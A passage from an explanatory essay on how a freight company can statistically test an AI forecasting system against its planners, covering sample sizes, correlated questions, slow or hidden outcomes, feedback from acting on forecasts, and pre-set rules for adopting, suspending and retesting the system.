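where s is the standard deviation of the differences. If s is 0.15 and δ is 0.02, n is (2.8 × 7.5)², or 441. The company can estimate s from a short pilot.

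Testing both forecasters on the same questions takes far fewer questions, because a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Suppose each forecaster's Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, and the correlation between the two forecasters' scores is 0.82. Then s is 0.15. If the company gave the forecasters different questions, it would need 2,450 questions for each.

But many questions share a cause. A national transport strike would affect all the ports in one country, for example. If the questions come in groups of m, and the differences within a group have a correlation of c, the company must multiply the sample by

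1 + (m − 1)c

If the questions come in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.2 within each group, the trial needs 2.8 times as many questions as it would if they were independent, or about 1,235. Asking about more ports in the same month adds little information. Forty questions correlated at 0.2 carry as much information as 4.5 independent ones, and adding more could never raise that above five. The company would do better to spread its questions over more months and countries.

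At five questions a month, even 441 independent questions would take more than seven years to collect. By then, the supplier would have replaced the candidate several times. A company with so few questions has to look for larger differences or pool its results with those of other companies. Detecting an improvement of 0.05 takes only 71 questions. Averaging several runs of the candidate may also help by reducing s. If s fell to 0.10, the company would need 196 questions to detect the difference of 0.02.

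Testing several candidates at once requires a stricter standard, because one may look better by chance. With three candidates, a simple correction raises the requirement from 441 to 589 questions. The company should also decide in advance when to analyse the results. If it checks at five equally spaced points and stops as soon as a difference looks significant, the risk of a false finding rises from 5% to about 14%.

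The company can't learn from a silent trial how planners would respond to the candidate's forecasts. Once a candidate has passed, the company can show its forecasts to planners in a random half of cases and compare decisions between the two halves. It can also use the log of first and final estimates to see how far planners followed the forecasts.

### When outcomes are slow, hidden or changed

Some outcomes take years, and the company may need an answer sooner. It can ask about earlier steps, such as whether a union will call a ballot by March, although skill at predicting ballots may not carry over to predicting strikes. It can also score old forecasts against a later, better-informed one, much as ForecastBench originally scored forecasts on unresolved prediction-market questions against the crowd's latest forecast.

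A later forecast can stand in for the outcome if it is well calibrated and uses everything the earlier forecasters knew. The expected difference between two forecasters' Brier scores then depends only on their squared distances from the later forecast. Suppose the planner said 30% in January, the candidate said 50%, and the best available forecast in May is 70%. The candidate leads by (0.3 − 0.7)² − (0.5 − 0.7)², or 0.12, which is also its expected lead in Brier score once the outcome is known. But the comparison is unfair if the May forecast comes from the candidate or from planners who have seen the candidate's forecasts. The company should treat this lead as provisional and recalculate it from the real outcome when that is known.

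Other outcomes are known only if someone checks. If the company forecasts the chance of damage in each of 1,000 containers and opens only the 100 with the highest forecasts, it will find every false alarm and no misses, so a system that misses a lot of damage could look excellent. To estimate the misses, the company can open a random sample of the other 900 and weight each opened container by the number it represents. If it opens 45 and finds damage in two, each represents 20 containers, and the estimate is 40 missed cases. The 95% interval runs from about 5 to 136, so a company that can't tolerate many misses would need a larger sample.

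Forecasts are hardest to test when they change the outcome. Xu and colleagues list this feedback among the field's open problems. Suppose a strike has a 60% chance of happening, the existing process forecasts this correctly, and the company offers the dockers a bonus that lowers the chance to 20%. Strikes will then follow only about 20% of such forecasts. If the company recalibrated on those outcomes, it would lower future forecasts to 20% and stop offering the bonus, and the strikes would return.

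Keeping the candidate's forecasts secret doesn't solve this problem, because the company still acts on the existing process. Suppose the candidate puts the same risk at 30%, which is too low.

| | Expected Brier score of existing process (60%) | Expected Brier score of candidate (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus, so the chance stays at 60% | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Bonus, so the chance falls to 20% | 0.32 | 0.17 |

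The candidate is worse at forecasting what would happen without a bonus, but it wins the trial because the company acted on the better forecast.

The company should therefore record every action it takes, and score forecasts of "a strike if we offer no bonus" only in cases where it offered none. Those cases must also be comparable with the rest. If managers withhold the bonus only when they privately know that a strike is unlikely, the cases without one will be unusually safe. When the existing forecast is near the threshold, say between 25% and 35%, offering a bonus and doing nothing cost about the same on average, so the company can decide by tossing a coin. The coin-toss cases without a bonus then give a fair test of both forecasters, and comparing them with the coin-toss cases that got one shows how much the bonus helps.

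Coin tosses near the threshold don't test forecasts of 80%, because those always lead to a bonus. To test them, the company would have to withhold the bonus in a small random share of high-risk cases. That may be acceptable when the risk is a late delivery, but not when it is harm to a patient's health, so some forecasts will remain untested.

### Rules for adopting, limiting and withdrawing a system

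People who have paid for a system, or grown fond of it, can find a reason to excuse almost any result. This is harder if they write down how they will judge the result before the trial begins. Patel and colleagues do this for their own claim that leaderboards mislead. They promise to publish the claim as refuted if it fails conditions set in advance. One condition is that some of the top three systems drop out of the top five in at least 10% of retests.

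The freight company might agree on the following rules before a trial of 441 independent questions.

| Decision | Rule |
|---|---|
| Adopt | The 95% interval for the improvement in Brier score is entirely above zero, and following the forecasts would have cost less than the present process, including the system's price. |
| Limit | The system meets that standard for a group of ports named before the trial, but not overall. Planners use it only for those ports. |
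| Keep the present process | The results meet neither standard. |
| Suspend | Eight or more strikes follow any 100 forecasts of less than 5%, or the supplier changes the model. |
| Retest | Six months have passed since the last test. |

With a standard deviation of 0.15, the interval in the first rule extends 0.014 on either side of the average, so the candidate would need an observed improvement of more than 0.014. A result below that doesn't show the two are equally good. If the candidate is much cheaper, the company could instead adopt it when the interval rules out a loss of accuracy larger than some amount, such as 0.01, but it has to choose that amount before seeing the results.

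The suspension rule's threshold of eight strikes balances false alarms against missed problems. If forecasts below 5% average 3% and are well calibrated, eight or more strikes would occur in 100 independent cases about 1% of the time. If the true risk has risen to 10%, the threshold would be reached 79% of the time. A threshold of five strikes would catch more problems but would also suspend a well-calibrated system in about 18% of checks.

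The retest rule is based on how quickly test results become less predictive. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* reports that, on a benchmark of coding problems, the error in predicting the next month's performance was more than twice as large when the last evaluation was twelve months old as when it was one month old. Forecasting performance may change at a different rate. A company that asks five questions a month can't repeat a full trial every six months, so its retest might consist of its fixed set of questions, a check of the most harmful errors, and any outcomes known by then. If that isn't enough to justify the original permission, the company should limit the system to decisions where it could tolerate a mistake.
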